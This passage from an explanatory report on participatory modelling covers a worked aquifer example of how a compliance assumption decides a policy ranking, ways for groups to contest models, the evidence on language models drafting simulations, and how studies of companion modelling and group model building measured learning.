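Participants can also lose the ability to object once the workshops end. The Cameroonian villagers received a copy of their model, and USAID received a copy of the Zambian one, but only the research team could modify either model. In Tanzania, the researchers had no money to go back, so the people who had made the diagrams never received the results.

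### One number that decides the result

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on a single assumption. A village draws its water from an aquifer, a layer of rock that stores water underground. The aquifer holds 100 units, with room for more, and gains 10 units a year from rain:

water next year = water this year + 10 − extraction

The village is choosing between a quota and a price. If everyone obeys the quota, the village extracts 8 units a year. If nobody does, it extracts 14. When only some people comply, extraction falls between these figures:

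extraction = 14 − 6 × the share of people who comply

The modeller assumes that with a price, the village would extract 9.5 units a year. The aquifer would then gain half a unit annually and hold 105 units after ten years.

With full compliance, the quota does much better than the price and leaves 120 units. With 60 per cent compliance, the village extracts 10.4 units a year and the quota leaves only 96. The two policies are equal at 75 per cent, so whoever sets the compliance figure in effect chooses the policy. The quota is better if the modeller assumes 80 per cent, and the price is better at 70 per cent. Both figures are reasonable guesses, but a group that sees only the final chart would not know that the result depends on a guess.

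Other numbers matter less to the choice. If the aquifer gains 9 units a year instead of 10, each policy leaves 10 fewer units after ten years, and they are still equal at 75 per cent compliance. The villagers therefore don't need to agree about rainfall to decide which policy comes out ahead, although rainfall does affect whether the aquifer is shrinking. But if the price works slightly less well than expected and people extract 10 units, the quota needs only 67 per cent compliance to match it.

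The constant compliance used so far is also an assumption. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of people obey the quota in the first year, and that compliance then falls by five percentage points a year as they notice their neighbours cheating. After five years the quota is ahead, with 104 units to the price's 102.5. After ten years the price is ahead, with 105 to 100.5. Which policy is ahead now depends on how long the modeller runs the simulation, and few participants would think to ask about that.

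The model also leaves out who goes without water. If water had a price, the poorest farmers might make most of the cuts in water use, and a chart of the water level would not show it.

Villagers know their neighbours better than a visiting modeller does, but they may not want to say truthfully in public how many would comply with a rule. When Barreteau and colleagues ran a three-day workshop in Senegal, players mostly chose to be farmers who worked their land intensively and repaid their debts. The researchers knew that real farmers were not always like this, and thought the players wanted to make a good impression. A modeller would do better to ask about compliance in private, look for records of compliance with a similar rule, and show the group the model's results for a range of compliance rates.

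### Ways to contest a model

The most thorough remedy is to build the model from scratch with the people who will use it. Gray and colleagues describe an Indian village where farmers blamed a severe groundwater shortage on a lack of rain. About 30 of the 240 farming households took part. They drew wells and fields on a blackboard from memory, decade by decade, then walked to each site to record its position. School pupils helped turn these records into digital maps. The number of working wells had risen from 76 in the 1970s to 198 in the following two decades, and then fallen to 59.

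The villagers and researchers used these maps to build a simple model of the water entering and leaving the ground. The villagers concluded that their own pumping mattered more than the rain. They used the model to compare plans, such as joining the wells into a shared network, and to monitor the ones they carried out. They kept the model and gave outsiders only the results, so they had far more control over it than participants in the other three projects had over theirs.

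This took 14 exercises over two years, led by a researcher who had settled in the village and later co-wrote the account of the work. There was no comparison village. Gray and colleagues think that the more complicated a model is, the less its users can own it. The Indian model was simple enough for villagers to check, but a question about how hundreds of farmers react to one another might need a more complicated one. Building a model together also doesn't guarantee equal influence, since a dominant participant can control a blackboard as easily as a researcher can.

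It takes less work to build a model first and let people play it as a game before they see it on a computer. The model's assumptions become rules that players have to follow, which makes a bad one easier to notice. In Senegal, the SHADOC model included social status, and players at a three-day workshop refused to accept that caste affected irrigation. They did agree that other social hierarchies had the same effect on who lent money to whom and who worked for whom, so the researchers replaced caste with a general form of hierarchy.

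The players may have been wrong. Two local observers thought the players may have been saying what was politically acceptable, since they had never met before, a presidential election was approaching, and caste officially no longer existed. People can dislike an assumption for reasons other than its accuracy, so an objection doesn't show that the assumption is false. The compromise was sensible here because it removed the offensive label and kept the mechanism that everyone accepted.

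Barreteau and colleagues report that after playing the game, people were comfortable choosing scenarios and discussing the computer's results. This is encouraging, but it is the researchers' own impression, and they had no comparison group that skipped the game.

Games are also slow. The full version of SHADOC would have needed about 60 people making similar choices more than 100 times, so the researchers had to simplify it. Even then, the half-day sessions never got past the second growing season, so they were too short to test how the system changed over time. Simplifying the game also meant that players who approved it had not approved the larger model behind it. The researchers therefore wrote a second, simpler program that matched the game exactly. Anyone who uses a game to explain a model should do the same, or tell the players what the game leaves out.

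A written list of assumptions takes much less work. Modellers have a standard format for describing agent-based models, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), and the Cameroonian team published its model's code with a description of this kind. Such documents are useful to other modellers, but a hunter or a booking clerk needs a page of ordinary sentences, such as "Three out of four farmers will obey the quota", with a note of who chose each figure and why.

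Some openness of this kind is probably necessary. Barreteau and colleagues cite earlier work in which negotiations failed after organisers had not shown everyone how the model was built. But openness is not enough, since people in the ADD-ComMod cases still struggled to challenge models after the modellers had taken precautions. A list of assumptions also includes only those its writer has noticed. The engineers who treat the land above a town as one unit may consider this normal practice and never think to list it.

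Rival models can expose assumptions that everybody in a profession takes for granted. In Pickering, consultants for the Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence, had tested two reservoirs upstream and concluded that only flood walls would reduce the risk enough. The walls were too expensive to build, and many residents had stopped trusting the agency. Landström and her colleagues then set up a group of local volunteers and researchers, including two flood modellers, which met six times between September 2007 and July 2008.

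The modellers arrived planning to use a sophisticated model. At the second meeting, residents corrected the agency's flood maps from memory and suggested holding water back with many small dams. The planned model could not represent these dams. The modellers had also written a simple teaching tool, which simulated an inch of rain falling on land that was already wet and traced where the water went. They extended it so that residents could use a laptop to place dams and see how the flow through the town changed. After the third meeting, they abandoned their original model and developed the teaching tool instead.

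Residents later helped to defend the new model. The consultants' reports seemed to contradict its assumptions about the size of the 2007 flood, and for a while the modellers doubted their work. Residents knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river on which the flood estimates were based. Modellers can't find this kind of fact in a dataset, and it came up because they had brought the problem back to the group.

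The rival model also had practical consequences. According to the University of Oxford's *Engaging communities in flood risk science and management*, the proposal for storing water upstream became part of a £700,000 government pilot project. The agency's local manager said that the group's work in finding places for the dams had saved the project money. Oxford wrote this account for a national assessment that rewards universities for influence outside academia, so it had a reason to emphasise success. Even so, the account is good evidence that the model changed what officials were willing to pay for. It is not evidence of how accurately the model predicted floods, and the modellers had not yet validated the model in the usual scientific way when the group first showed it to the public.

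Few towns can expect two university modellers to abandon their own plans to help them. Landstrom, Becker and colleagues (2019) describe a less demanding technique, Community Modelling, in which residents work with free software that technical experts already know. Language models may reduce the effort further by drafting rival models. Deciding what to do when two models disagree is harder. If each model comes with its own expert, participants may trust the expert they already liked. A second model is most useful when someone can identify the assumption that makes the results differ, and the group can then find out which version is closer to the truth.

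Finally, participants can choose the sensitivity runs. In the Portuguese project, the researchers did these runs between workshops, as modellers usually do. Once a model is running, doing them in the meeting takes only minutes. A villager can ask for 60 per cent compliance instead of 80 and see the ranking reverse. Asking for a run takes no programming skill, and the participant only has to show that the decision depends on the modeller's figure, not that the figure is wrong.

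There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Experience in Senegal suggests that people can choose runs sensibly once they understand a model, and villagers in Mae Salaep used a simulation to compare ways of sharing water. Neither project tested whether choosing the runs made participants more likely to challenge an assumption. Changing a number also cannot reveal a missing variable. In Pickering, for example, adjusting the rainfall in a model that left out small dams could not have shown their value.

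A plain list and a few runs chosen by participants take little effort, so it makes sense for any group to begin with them. If changing a disputed number reverses the ranking, the group knows what to investigate before it decides, and if the change makes no difference, people can stop arguing about it. But rerunning the model can't answer an objection that it leaves out something important. In that case, the group needs to rebuild the model or get another one.

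## Using a language model to draft the shared model

Few groups can rebuild their model or get an alternative, because the work can take a modeller weeks. A language model can draft a list of variables, a diagram or a working program in about a minute, using what participants said or a summary of it. Somebody still has to choose the question, write the instructions and check the result. If the language model fills a gap in the group's account, the person using it may not realise there was one, whereas a human modeller usually knows what they have filled in.

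### From a description to a working simulation

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, present a workflow for turning a plain description into a program. They tested it with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, the faster of two versions OpenAI then offered.

One test case was the lake problem, a standard exercise in environmental planning. A town's farms and factories earn money but pollute a lake, which removes some of the pollution naturally and recycles some of it:

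pollution next year = pollution this year + the town's emissions + natural inflow + recycling − removal

Above a certain threshold, recycling outpaces removal and the damage becomes irreversible. The town has to choose how much to emit each year.

The workflow has four steps. First, the researcher pastes in the description and asks ChatGPT to list the parts of a model: what changes over time, what people can decide, the rules for how each year leads to the next, the aims, the random influences, the fixed numbers and the numbers that nobody can determine precisely. If the description is incomplete, ChatGPT fills the gaps from general knowledge and people correct the result.

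Next, ChatGPT describes the problem from several perspectives, each with its own decisions and aims. For the lake, these were the perspectives of the local community, which decides how much to emit, and an environmental regulator. ChatGPT proposed that the regulator could cap emissions, tax them or remove pollution. The prompt specifies separate aims instead of one weighted score. This is a good choice because setting weights would mean deciding in advance how much the regulator's aims count against the community's.

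The third step combines the perspectives into one model, in which everyone's decisions affect the same lake. In the fourth step, ChatGPT writes the model as a Python program. A user can then enter decisions and values for the uncertain quantities, and see the result for each aim.

The researcher checks the first three steps against a checklist based on the ODD format for describing models, and then tests the program. In the lake case, one test compared the program's results with those of a published version.

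The other test case was a wind-power company bidding against four other producers in an electricity market. Pei and colleagues tested it with a full description and with a brief one that left out many details. They ran each version four times and counted the rounds of correction.

| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
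| Add perspectives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

In one lake run, ChatGPT's first draft treated the threshold as a fixed number, although it depends on how fast the lake recycles and removes pollution. The program then miscalculated the threshold and made a mistake in the random natural inflow. In the electricity market, when supply exceeded demand, the program accepted only part of a bid made at exactly the market price. Many real auctions work this way, but the description said that the market accepts such bids. Someone who knew electricity auctions but hadn't read the description closely could easily have missed this error.

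After the corrections, the lake programs matched the published version apart from random variation. This is a good result for so few corrections, but no real stakeholders took part. Pei and colleagues supplied the descriptions, named the two perspectives in advance and corrected ChatGPT until its answers fitted a specification they already had. ChatGPT's first list contained on average 8 of the 29 components in that specification when it was given the brief description, and 28 when it was given the full one. The researchers could tell what was missing, but a real group starting from the brief description would have had no specification to check against and might have accepted whatever ChatGPT put in the gaps.

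A response passed the test if it contained everything in the specification and added nothing that contradicted it, so ChatGPT could add a variable that nobody had mentioned without needing a correction.

Realistic models may need far more work. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes an earlier project that used a language model to rebuild two published healthcare simulations. The rebuilds took 22 and 31 rounds of expert guidance, and only one reproduced the published results.

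### How accurate the drafts are

Language models have become good at turning clear sentences about cause and effect into a diagram, which is one narrow part of the modeller's job. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on sentences about made-up things, so that general knowledge would not help, and their average score was 50 per cent. In *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026), seven mostly newer models scored between 83 and 100 per cent on the same kind of test.

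Scores are lower when the text doesn't spell everything out. In another set of Metcalf and Schoenberg's tests, the language model reads a short text about a real situation and has to include the variables and links that experts consider essential. None of the seven language models passed more than one of the three tests when drawing diagrams. There were just three tests, and one missing link is enough to fail, so this result only hints at a weakness.

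When asked to build stock-and-flow simulations, the seven models passed between 52 and 63 per cent of all the tests. Every model passed at least 71 per cent of the tests when it only had to explain the errors in a simulation, but none passed more than 43 per cent when it had to fix them. It therefore makes sense to ask for a critique first and then for one repair at a time.

There is much less evidence about using language models to draft agent-based models such as SHADOC, the Senegalese irrigation model. Vanhée, Borit and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies in *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* and found that most used a language model inside the simulation, to produce the agents' decisions or conversations. Only one focused on writing the simulation's code.

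The wording of the prompt can change the drafted model a great deal. *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling* (Botello, Llinas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three textbook stories, using five prompts for each. In one story, a business borrows to cover a shortage of cash, then needs more cash to pay the interest. The textbook's diagram has three variables. With four of the prompts, GPT-4o found all three but added so many others that only 30 to 38 per cent of its variables matched the textbook's. One of these diagrams had no feedback loop.

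GPT-4o reproduced the textbook diagram only when the prompt also described a few standard patterns, including the right one. In a real project, people would already need to know a good deal about how the problem works to be sure of including the right pattern.

*A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning* (Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, conference paper, July 2026) compares an AI-drafted diagram with one made by a group of experts. The experts built a diagram of what drives birth rates over three group model building sessions and a workshop. The researchers then gave ChatGPT-4o a written summary of the problem and asked it to produce its own diagram. The experts' diagram reflected local policy and family life, while ChatGPT's relied on general forces such as education, urbanisation and modernisation. Some of the variables in ChatGPT's diagram were ambiguous, and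 some of the loops didn't close.

The team saw the two diagrams as complementary and merged them, which is reasonable because specialists can overlook a general trend. A panel of specialists then reviewed the merged diagram, but the paper doesn't report how many of ChatGPT's links they kept or rejected. That number would have helped to show whether ChatGPT's additions were insights or padding.

### Who controls a model that is cheap to change

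The hopeful view is that faster drafting weakens the modeller's control. In Pickering, residents could test small dams only because two university modellers gave up their own plans. With a language model, a resident could ask to add the dams to the model and see their effect in the same meeting. People who distrusted the result could ask for a rival model, and the modeller could no longer refuse for lack of time.

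Language models can produce drafts quickly. Metcalf and Schoenberg report that the better-scoring models took about 17 to 50 seconds for a diagram task and about a minute for a simulation task. Pei and colleagues note that the chat log also preserves a record of how the shared model developed, which participants could consult later.

But a language model can damage a diagram while changing it. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) tested whether language models could add links to an existing diagram and keep everything already there. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all eight tests. Kimi K2.5, the best overall of the models that Leitch ran on his own computer, passed one. The local models tended to drop old links and invent new ones to close a loop. This is a problem for groups that need a local model because they don't want to send confidential interviews to an outside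 company. The harder tests began with only four to seven links, while the diagrams that Tanzanian villagers made averaged 90.

Checking a change also takes longer than making it. Finding the errors in the lake program required someone who understood probability distributions, and most groups have no more than one such person, the modeller. Participants might therefore be able to request any change they like but still depend on the modeller to tell them whether it worked.

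One worry is that a language model will fill gaps with plausible defaults that nobody proposed and nobody notices. A program can't run until every quantity has a value, so a language model asked to write one has to supply whatever the group left out. There is good evidence that language models also add things when they don't need to. When Leitch set a maximum size for the diagram in his tests, models run on a company's servers added extra links 33 per cent of the time, and models run on his own computer did so 49 per cent of the time.

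Stronger language models have appeared since these tests and will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but they may add just as many components that weren't in the description. Pei and colleagues avoided ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, partly because it consistently added such components.

The hospital waiting list shows how much a default can matter. Suppose a language model drafts the simulation and assumes that the hospital cancels 10 per cent of its planned operations, which sounds realistic but which nobody in the group said. When the group tests hiring staff for 120 operations a week, the program counts only 108. The group's 120 was the number of operations performed, so the draft has subtracted cancellations that the group had already allowed for. As a result, the list settles at about 560 people instead of 480, and the wait falls by less than one week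 instead of two.

*ChatXmile*, a tool presented in July 2026, tests each AI draft with fixed checks of its units and structure and a trial run. These checks catch many technical faults, but a draft can pass them and run without an error message even if it contains an assumption that nobody in the group proposed.

Human modellers also fill gaps, and their additions can usefully remind people of something they forgot. Additions are dangerous when they look the same as everything else in the model.

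Defaults are also likely to be less accurate for some people than others. Schoenberg and colleagues point out that children, older adults, indigenous societies and places with little internet access contribute less of the text from which language models learn. A default about how people share water is therefore more likely to be wrong in a Thai hill village than in a European city.

Both views could be right about the same meeting if participants ask for many changes to the visible parts of the shared model but miss its hidden assumptions. The evidence that language models add unrequested material is fairly strong, but none of these studies measured whether participants notice it or tested whether they gain control when they can ask for changes on the spot.

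An experiment could distinguish between the two claims. Researchers would give several groups the same AI draft, containing a few planted assumptions that change which option comes out ahead. Some of these groups would see labels on everything the AI had added, and others would not. A third set of groups would work with a human modeller instead. If the hopeful view is right, people in the AI groups should get more changes made to the model's structure than people working with a human modeller, and the ideas should come from participants with little influence as well as from the modeller. If the worried view is right, the groups without labels should leave the planted assumptions in place, even when they change much else in the model.

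A cheaper study could have a language model draft a shared model from the transcript of an old workshop. The original participants would then mark each item they remembered someone saying. Comparing the draft with the transcript would show how much the AI had added, and the participants' marks would show how much of that they mistook for the group's own.

### Tracing a draft back to the group

Until such results exist, a group that uses an AI draft should be able to see where every part of it came from. Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole, but each step addresses a fault seen in actual drafts.

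It's best to write a specification before writing the program. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes such a workflow, which turns a sketch of a queue into a structured description that people can correct before any simulation exists.

Someone then traces each variable, link and number to a speaker or a source. For the hospital, part of the result might look like this.

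| Item in the draft | Where it came from | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| The list holds 600 people | Hospital records | Keeps it |
| Each week cut from the wait brings ten more referrals | The booking clerk's guess | Tries two as well as ten |
| Doctors hear about a shorter wait immediately | Added by the AI | Asks some family doctors |
| The hospital cancels 10 per cent of operations | Added by the AI | Removes it, since 120 already allows for cancellations |

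A language model can draft this table, but a person should check the draft against the transcript, because an AI can also attribute a remark to someone who never made it. Each entry should include the quote it relies on.

Izadbakhsh and colleagues did something similar with published research. They gave ChatGPT articles and reports and told it to support every suggested change with a reason and a relevant passage. This helps catch invented links, but a published passage can't show that the link holds locally or that anyone in the group believes it. The table should therefore distinguish what a participant said from what a publication supports.

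Anything the AI adds stays out of the model until the group accepts it. If the program can't run without a number the group hasn't accepted, the group can run it with a high and a low value. A large model may have dozens of such numbers, so the group should first discuss those that change which option ranks first, as the compliance rate did in the aquifer example.

Participants then explain the model in their own words. The clerk might say, "When the wait gets shorter, doctors send us more people, so the list stops shrinking." If this differs from what the program does, either the program or the explanation needs correcting. Asking people to explain works better than asking whether they agree, because many will defer to a model that looks expert. It also reveals any part that nobody can explain, and the group shouldn't base a decision on that part.

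Finally, the modeller gives the same transcript to a different language model, or uses a differently worded prompt, without including the first draft. The group compares which option comes out best in each version and which assumptions appear in only one. Differences in wording matter less. Botello and colleagues found that one of GPT-4o's diagrams matched few of the textbook's links because it tracked the cash available instead of the cash needed. That choice reversed some effects but left the logic the same.

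If the two drafts favour different options, the group should look for the assumption responsible. Agreement is less informative, because language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same default assumptions. A diagram that participants draw before seeing any AI draft is a more independent check. *Automating Group Model Building Sessions with LLM-Based Agents Acting as Domain Experts* proposes that AI agents play the experts and produce a preliminary diagram before any stakeholder is involved. This could save people time, but the convener should withhold that diagram until the participants have drawn their own.

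## Whether a shared simulation changes understanding in the field

Tracing each part of a model to its source shows what a group put into it, but not whether people learned anything from it. Reports on participatory modelling often refer to "learning" or "shared understanding" without specifying whether people came to know more about the system, understand how others see it, agree with one another, or act differently.

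In the hospital, the managers might learn that shorter waits bring in more referrals, and that the booking clerk has thought so for years. Neither discovery commits them to hiring staff, and even if they all agree to hire, they may never advertise the posts. Progress on one outcome can also set back another, since two people who come to understand each other may find that they disagree more than they had thought.

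Rouwette and Vennix, in *Process and outcomes of modeling*, use the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour to explain why people who have changed their minds may not change what they do. According to this theory, how hard people try to do something depends on whether they expect good results, whether people who matter to them would approve, and whether they think they can do it. A simulation can change the results people expect, but it does much less to change a boss's disapproval or a lack of money in the budget.

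### How to measure each outcome

| Outcome | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more about the system | Answers to the same questions, or diagrams of the system, from before and after | People say they learned a lot |
| Knowing how others see it | Each person predicts a colleague's answers, and the evaluator checks them against the real ones | People say they understand their colleagues better |
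| Agreeing | People rate the same aims and options privately, before and after | Nobody objects at the end of the meeting |
| Acting differently | Records or observation of what people do months later | People say they have changed or intend to |

Interviews are the best way to find out why people changed their minds. Akkermans and Vennix (1997), in *Clients’ opinions on group model-building*, interviewed about 80 per cent of the participants in six commercial projects. They split transcripts of some 70 hours of talk into short passages, labelled each by topic, such as communication or commitment, and scored each topic with pluses and minuses. But Akkermans had been the consultant on all six projects, and few clients want to tell a consultant that his work didn't help. To guard against this, the researchers had an assistant draft the summaries and checked that the interviewees recognised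 the conclusions.

Questionnaires cost less and make projects easier to compare, but their results depend heavily on the wording. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom (1999), in *Group model building: A review of assessment studies*, give the example of a questionnaire on commitment that asked people whether everyone would loyally follow a plan if they made it with colleagues using the same approach. Someone could say yes out of enthusiasm for the method without intending to carry out the plan the group had just made.

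*On Evaluating the Performance of Problem Structuring Methods* (Rouwette, Vennix and Felling, 2009) describes a dispute about how far to trust such answers. Colin Eden, who developed another method for helping groups to structure problems, warned that people may misremember a session, and that long interviews sometimes change how questionnaire results are interpreted. He also thought that a controlled experiment would remove key features of the real situation. Another researcher, Finlay, pointed out that even complicated situations must contain regularities, which questionnaires and field experiments can detect. Finlay's point matters more to anyone choosing a method, because past success is a reason to use a method again only if something carries over from one project to the next.

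Evaluators can also ask people to draw diagrams of what they think causes what, before and after the project, and compare them. Suppose the hospital's director and the booking clerk each draw what affects the waiting list. Before the sessions, the director draws six arrows and the clerk draws five. Two arrows appear in both diagrams, so they share two of nine different arrows, or 22 per cent. Afterwards, each draws seven arrows and five appear in both diagrams, so they share five of nine, or 56 per cent.

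The two people's diagrams are now more alike, but they may still be wrong. If the modeller had left out the clerk's feedback loop, the clerk might have dropped it too, and the diagrams would have overlapped more because the clerk had forgotten something true. To find out whether people learned about the system, an evaluator has to compare their diagrams with good outside evidence as well as with one another. Drawing the first diagram can also change what people think, because it makes them organise their ideas, so some of the change may come from the test.

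Most field evaluations rely on participants' own reports. These are good evidence of whether people felt heard, what they remember and whether they would come again, but poor evidence of how much their understanding changed, because participants have to recall what they used to think and may say what they believe the researcher wants to hear. A high satisfaction score for an AI tool has the same weakness.

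### What people said about companion modelling

The ADD-ComMod evaluation mostly collected self-reports, along with the evaluators' own judgements. In these counts by Aubert and Perez, each cell gives favourable comments first and unfavourable ones second.

| Effect | All 18 cases | Role-playing workshops | Scenario workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of knowledge | 88 to 41 | 39 to 11 | 9 to 7 |
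| Change in perceptions | 43 to 22 | 25 to 7 | 5 to 1 |
| Help in interacting with others | 50 to 29 | 30 to 20 | 8 to 2 |
| Space for exchange | 71 to 49 | 39 to 23 | 14 to 15 |
| Change in practice | 35 to 17 | 18 to 18 | 1 to 6 |
| Autonomy | 29 to 24 | 12 to 14 | 3 to 2 |
| Legitimacy | 36 to 65 | 9 to 30 | 3 to 15 |

The seven effects did not include agreement, so these figures give little evidence of whether people came to want the same thing. Comments on knowledge are about the system itself, while comments on perceptions and on interacting with others come closest to showing whether participants understood how other people saw the system.

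Across all 18 cases, legitimacy was the only effect that drew more criticism than praise. The category also covers doubts about who took part, so this doesn't mean that participants rejected the models. In role-playing workshops, the evaluators' doubts were mostly about people who should have been there and weren't. Participants can learn a great deal from a game without gaining the right to decide for people who were absent.

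Aubert and Perez trace many of the 49 criticisms of the space for exchange to frustration that the process was too short or not ambitious enough. Some of these criticisms suggest that participants found the process useful.

These counts depend partly on how much the evaluator wrote down, so they don't measure how much changed. Two projects in Bolivia with the same main evaluator accounted for about a quarter of the favourable comments on knowledge (22 of 88) and on exchange (18 of 71). The projects may have been unusually good, or the evaluator unusually thorough.

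Ranking projects by these counts can even give the wrong order. Catalyst, the Australian regional planning project, received 3 favourable comments on knowledge and 6 unfavourable ones, while AtollGame received 5 favourable comments and no unfavourable ones. Yet Jones, who evaluated both projects, and colleagues judged Catalyst more successful at building shared knowledge.

The figures for practice are the least reliable. Role-playing workshops alone have 18 unfavourable comments on practice, but the total for all 18 cases is only 17, and Aubert and Perez do not explain the mismatch. They point to how few comments there were on practice, and conclude that informing people better is necessary for a collective decision but not enough. About two thirds of the comments were favourable for both practice and knowledge, but they don't take this to mean that companion modelling was as good at changing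 what people do as at producing knowledge.

### Why games drew more praise than scenarios

The role-playing games received 172 favourable comments and 123 unfavourable ones. The scenario workshops, where people discuss what might happen under different policies, received 43 favourable comments and 48 unfavourable ones.

The games did especially well on knowledge and perceptions, which fits what players did. A landowner who plays a round as a water official, or watches a neighbour run out of water, learns things that are hard to learn from a chart. Aubert and Perez write that individual perceptions broadened during the games, and participants, designers and evaluators all thought something important had happened in them.

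We can't conclude from this that scenarios teach people less. Scenario workshops often came at the end of a project, and Aubert and Perez think they attracted complaints from people disappointed that the project had gone no further. Powerful participants were also more likely to obstruct or manipulate the process at this stage. The category also includes methods from projects that did not claim to be companion modelling, such as the risk analysis used in Hawkesbury. Only 16 comments on these workshops concerned knowledge, so reclassifying two or three of them would change the result.

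The assessment also depended on who was commenting. Participants made 91 favourable comments about the role-playing workshops and 48 unfavourable ones, while evaluators made 38 favourable and 53 unfavourable. On changes in practice, participants made 10 positive comments and 5 negative, and evaluators made 5 positive and 11 negative. Anyone who had asked only the participants would have reported a success. Participants know better than an evaluator what they do at home, but they also have more reason to be polite. Without records of what people did, it is impossible to tell which group was right.

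### What followed from the projects

Aubert and Perez also list what the 18 projects produced. Five led to a contract or a regulation, and in three the group became a lasting body. Seven led to a new project or to training. Fifteen produced publications and 14 produced computer programs. They admit that this could make companion modelling look like a purely academic exercise, but point out that 11 of the 18 produced an agreement, a lasting body, or a new project or training.

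Five agreements from 18 projects is a modest result, but not every project aimed for an agreement. Sixteen aimed to share or increase knowledge, 12 to make negotiations easier, and only 8 to draw up a management plan. Some of the five agreements might have come about without a model, since officials and water users also reach agreements in ordinary meetings.

Aubert and Perez argue that modellers are responsible only for how well they run the process, because acting on its results is a political choice. This is reasonable where someone outside the group made the final decision. In Mae Salaep, for example, a better simulation would not have made the president of the sub-district council fund the villagers' plan.

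The argument is less convincing for autonomy. In 14 cases, some participants wanted to go on using the approach, in the same place or on new problems, but participants felt able to do so by themselves in only two cases. Modellers also decide how much of the method to teach.

### AtollGame, Catalyst and Hawkesbury

Jones and colleagues compare designers' and participants' accounts of three projects, which makes it easier to see which of the four outcomes each achieved. They conclude that all three gave people with different views a place to talk without feeling threatened. Results for learning were mixed, and the projects had led to little collective practice by the time they were evaluated.

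On Tarawa, 13 of the 16 players were interviewed, and all 13 said they had been able to express their views on groundwater. One explained that people there rarely discuss land outside the family, and was relieved to find that others thought the same way. Another valued playing in the local language because everyone understood one another. The designers saw the language as a problem because they would never be able to analyse much of what the players had said.

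A few players said the game had given them empathy for others, and some landowners felt better prepared to negotiate with the government. Near the end, the group built a flowchart of possible financial, technical and social solutions, and concluded that the existing situation was unsustainable. The designers considered this an important piece of shared analysis, but none of the players mentioned it three years later.

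Then players who refused to compromise blocked the last discussions, and the body funding the wider water project ignored the workshop's results and pursued its own solutions. But most of the landowners said they had changed something at home to keep their groundwater cleaner, and many of them thought this had been the project's aim.

AtollGame therefore failed to produce the collective action its designers wanted, but it may have led to individual action, which was not their main goal. The theory of planned behaviour could explain the difference, since landowners controlled how they looked after their own wells but not how the government ran its pumps. The evidence for the changes at home is weak, though, because some players confused the game with other water campaigns, which could also have taught them to protect their wells.

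Catalyst had far more time. Its team ran more than 50 workshops for planning staff from local, state and federal government, people from industry, and a smaller number of residents. Participants began with diagrams, moved on to scenarios and then helped build a simulator.

Seven of the eight people interviewed thought the diagram workshops were the most successful part. One recalled that when somebody raised a new issue, the others asked where it would fit rather than dismissing it, and then nearly everyone could add what affected it. This is fairly specific evidence that people were working on one another's ideas, and more persuasive than a general remark about having learned a lot.

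The scenario workshops went worse. They covered too many broad futures, and participants were unsure what to do or how the team would use the results. Most interviewees said they had not felt comfortable sharing opinions there. A few doubted that the simulator reflected what people had said in the workshops.

Most participants still hoped that the region would adopt the simulator, with a few modifications. But nobody in the region could use it as delivered, and only CSIRO, the Australian national science agency that ran the project, had the skills to modify it. A language model that can edit code might now supply part of that skill, though the region would still need someone who could check the changes. Some participants had also lost interest during long gaps between workshops, or had changed jobs and been replaced by someone who had missed the earlier sessions.

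The designers complained that people had paid too much attention to the simulator and not enough to learning how to plan. Participants said they learned most while drawing the diagrams, before the simulator existed. This is only one project, and diagrams are also easier to remember than software that never fully worked. Still, it is a reason not to credit a simulation with everything people learn while developing it.

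The Hawkesbury project, which was preparing a management plan for an estuary, planned three workshops. Jones and colleagues describe the second, a one-day meeting at which 19 people from government agencies and industry, but no residents, assessed risks to the estuary. The agency staff spoke more openly than they had when residents were in the room, and some described the discussion as honest. But at least one participant felt it would be unethical to endorse some of the data without asking the community. The team addressed this concern at the next workshop.

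Lack of time limited what participants learned from one another. The team had planned small groups but had to use pairs, so each person exchanged ideas with fewer people, and specialists did not always get the risks they knew best. Some participants rated risks they admitted knowing little about. The form sensibly let them mark how uncertain they were, but several still worried that the plan would rest on perceptions rather than facts.

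This workshop was meant to rank the risks, and people would choose what to do about them in the third, so the lack of collective action should not count against it. The evidence was also thin, though in a different way from AtollGame's. Participants were given a 15-minute questionnaire while the day was still fresh in their minds, but only about 60 per cent returned it, and it left little room to explain an answer.

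### What the reviews of group model building found

In the best-known review of group model building, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom examined 107 cases. The cases were reported and assessed in such different ways that the researchers described their conclusions as preliminary and called for more standardised assessments.

Their 1999 working version, which covers 81 cases, gives counts for each outcome. The reviewers recorded a success or a failure only when a report mentioned one, so the last column shows how often reports mentioned neither.

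| Outcome | Achieved | Not achieved | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| More insight into the problem | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Changes in individual behaviour | 21 | 1 | 59 |
| Changes in the organisation or system | 33 | 3 | 45 |

Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom also report that groups reached consensus in 37 cases and did not in 3. But their breakdown by type of study adds up to only 27 successes, so one of the figures must be wrong.

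Of the 71 cases that mentioned insight, 67 reported success. However, 67 of all 81 cases were qualitative case studies, whose authors drew their conclusions mainly from watching the project. Consultants have good reasons to see insight in a project they run, and clients who have paid for it may have reasons to agree. The reviewers were concerned about how few reports described failures. A single project, on carrying out a service company's strategy, failed on insight, communication, commitment, consensus and organisational change. Its topic was politically sensitive and too broad for the group to focus on.

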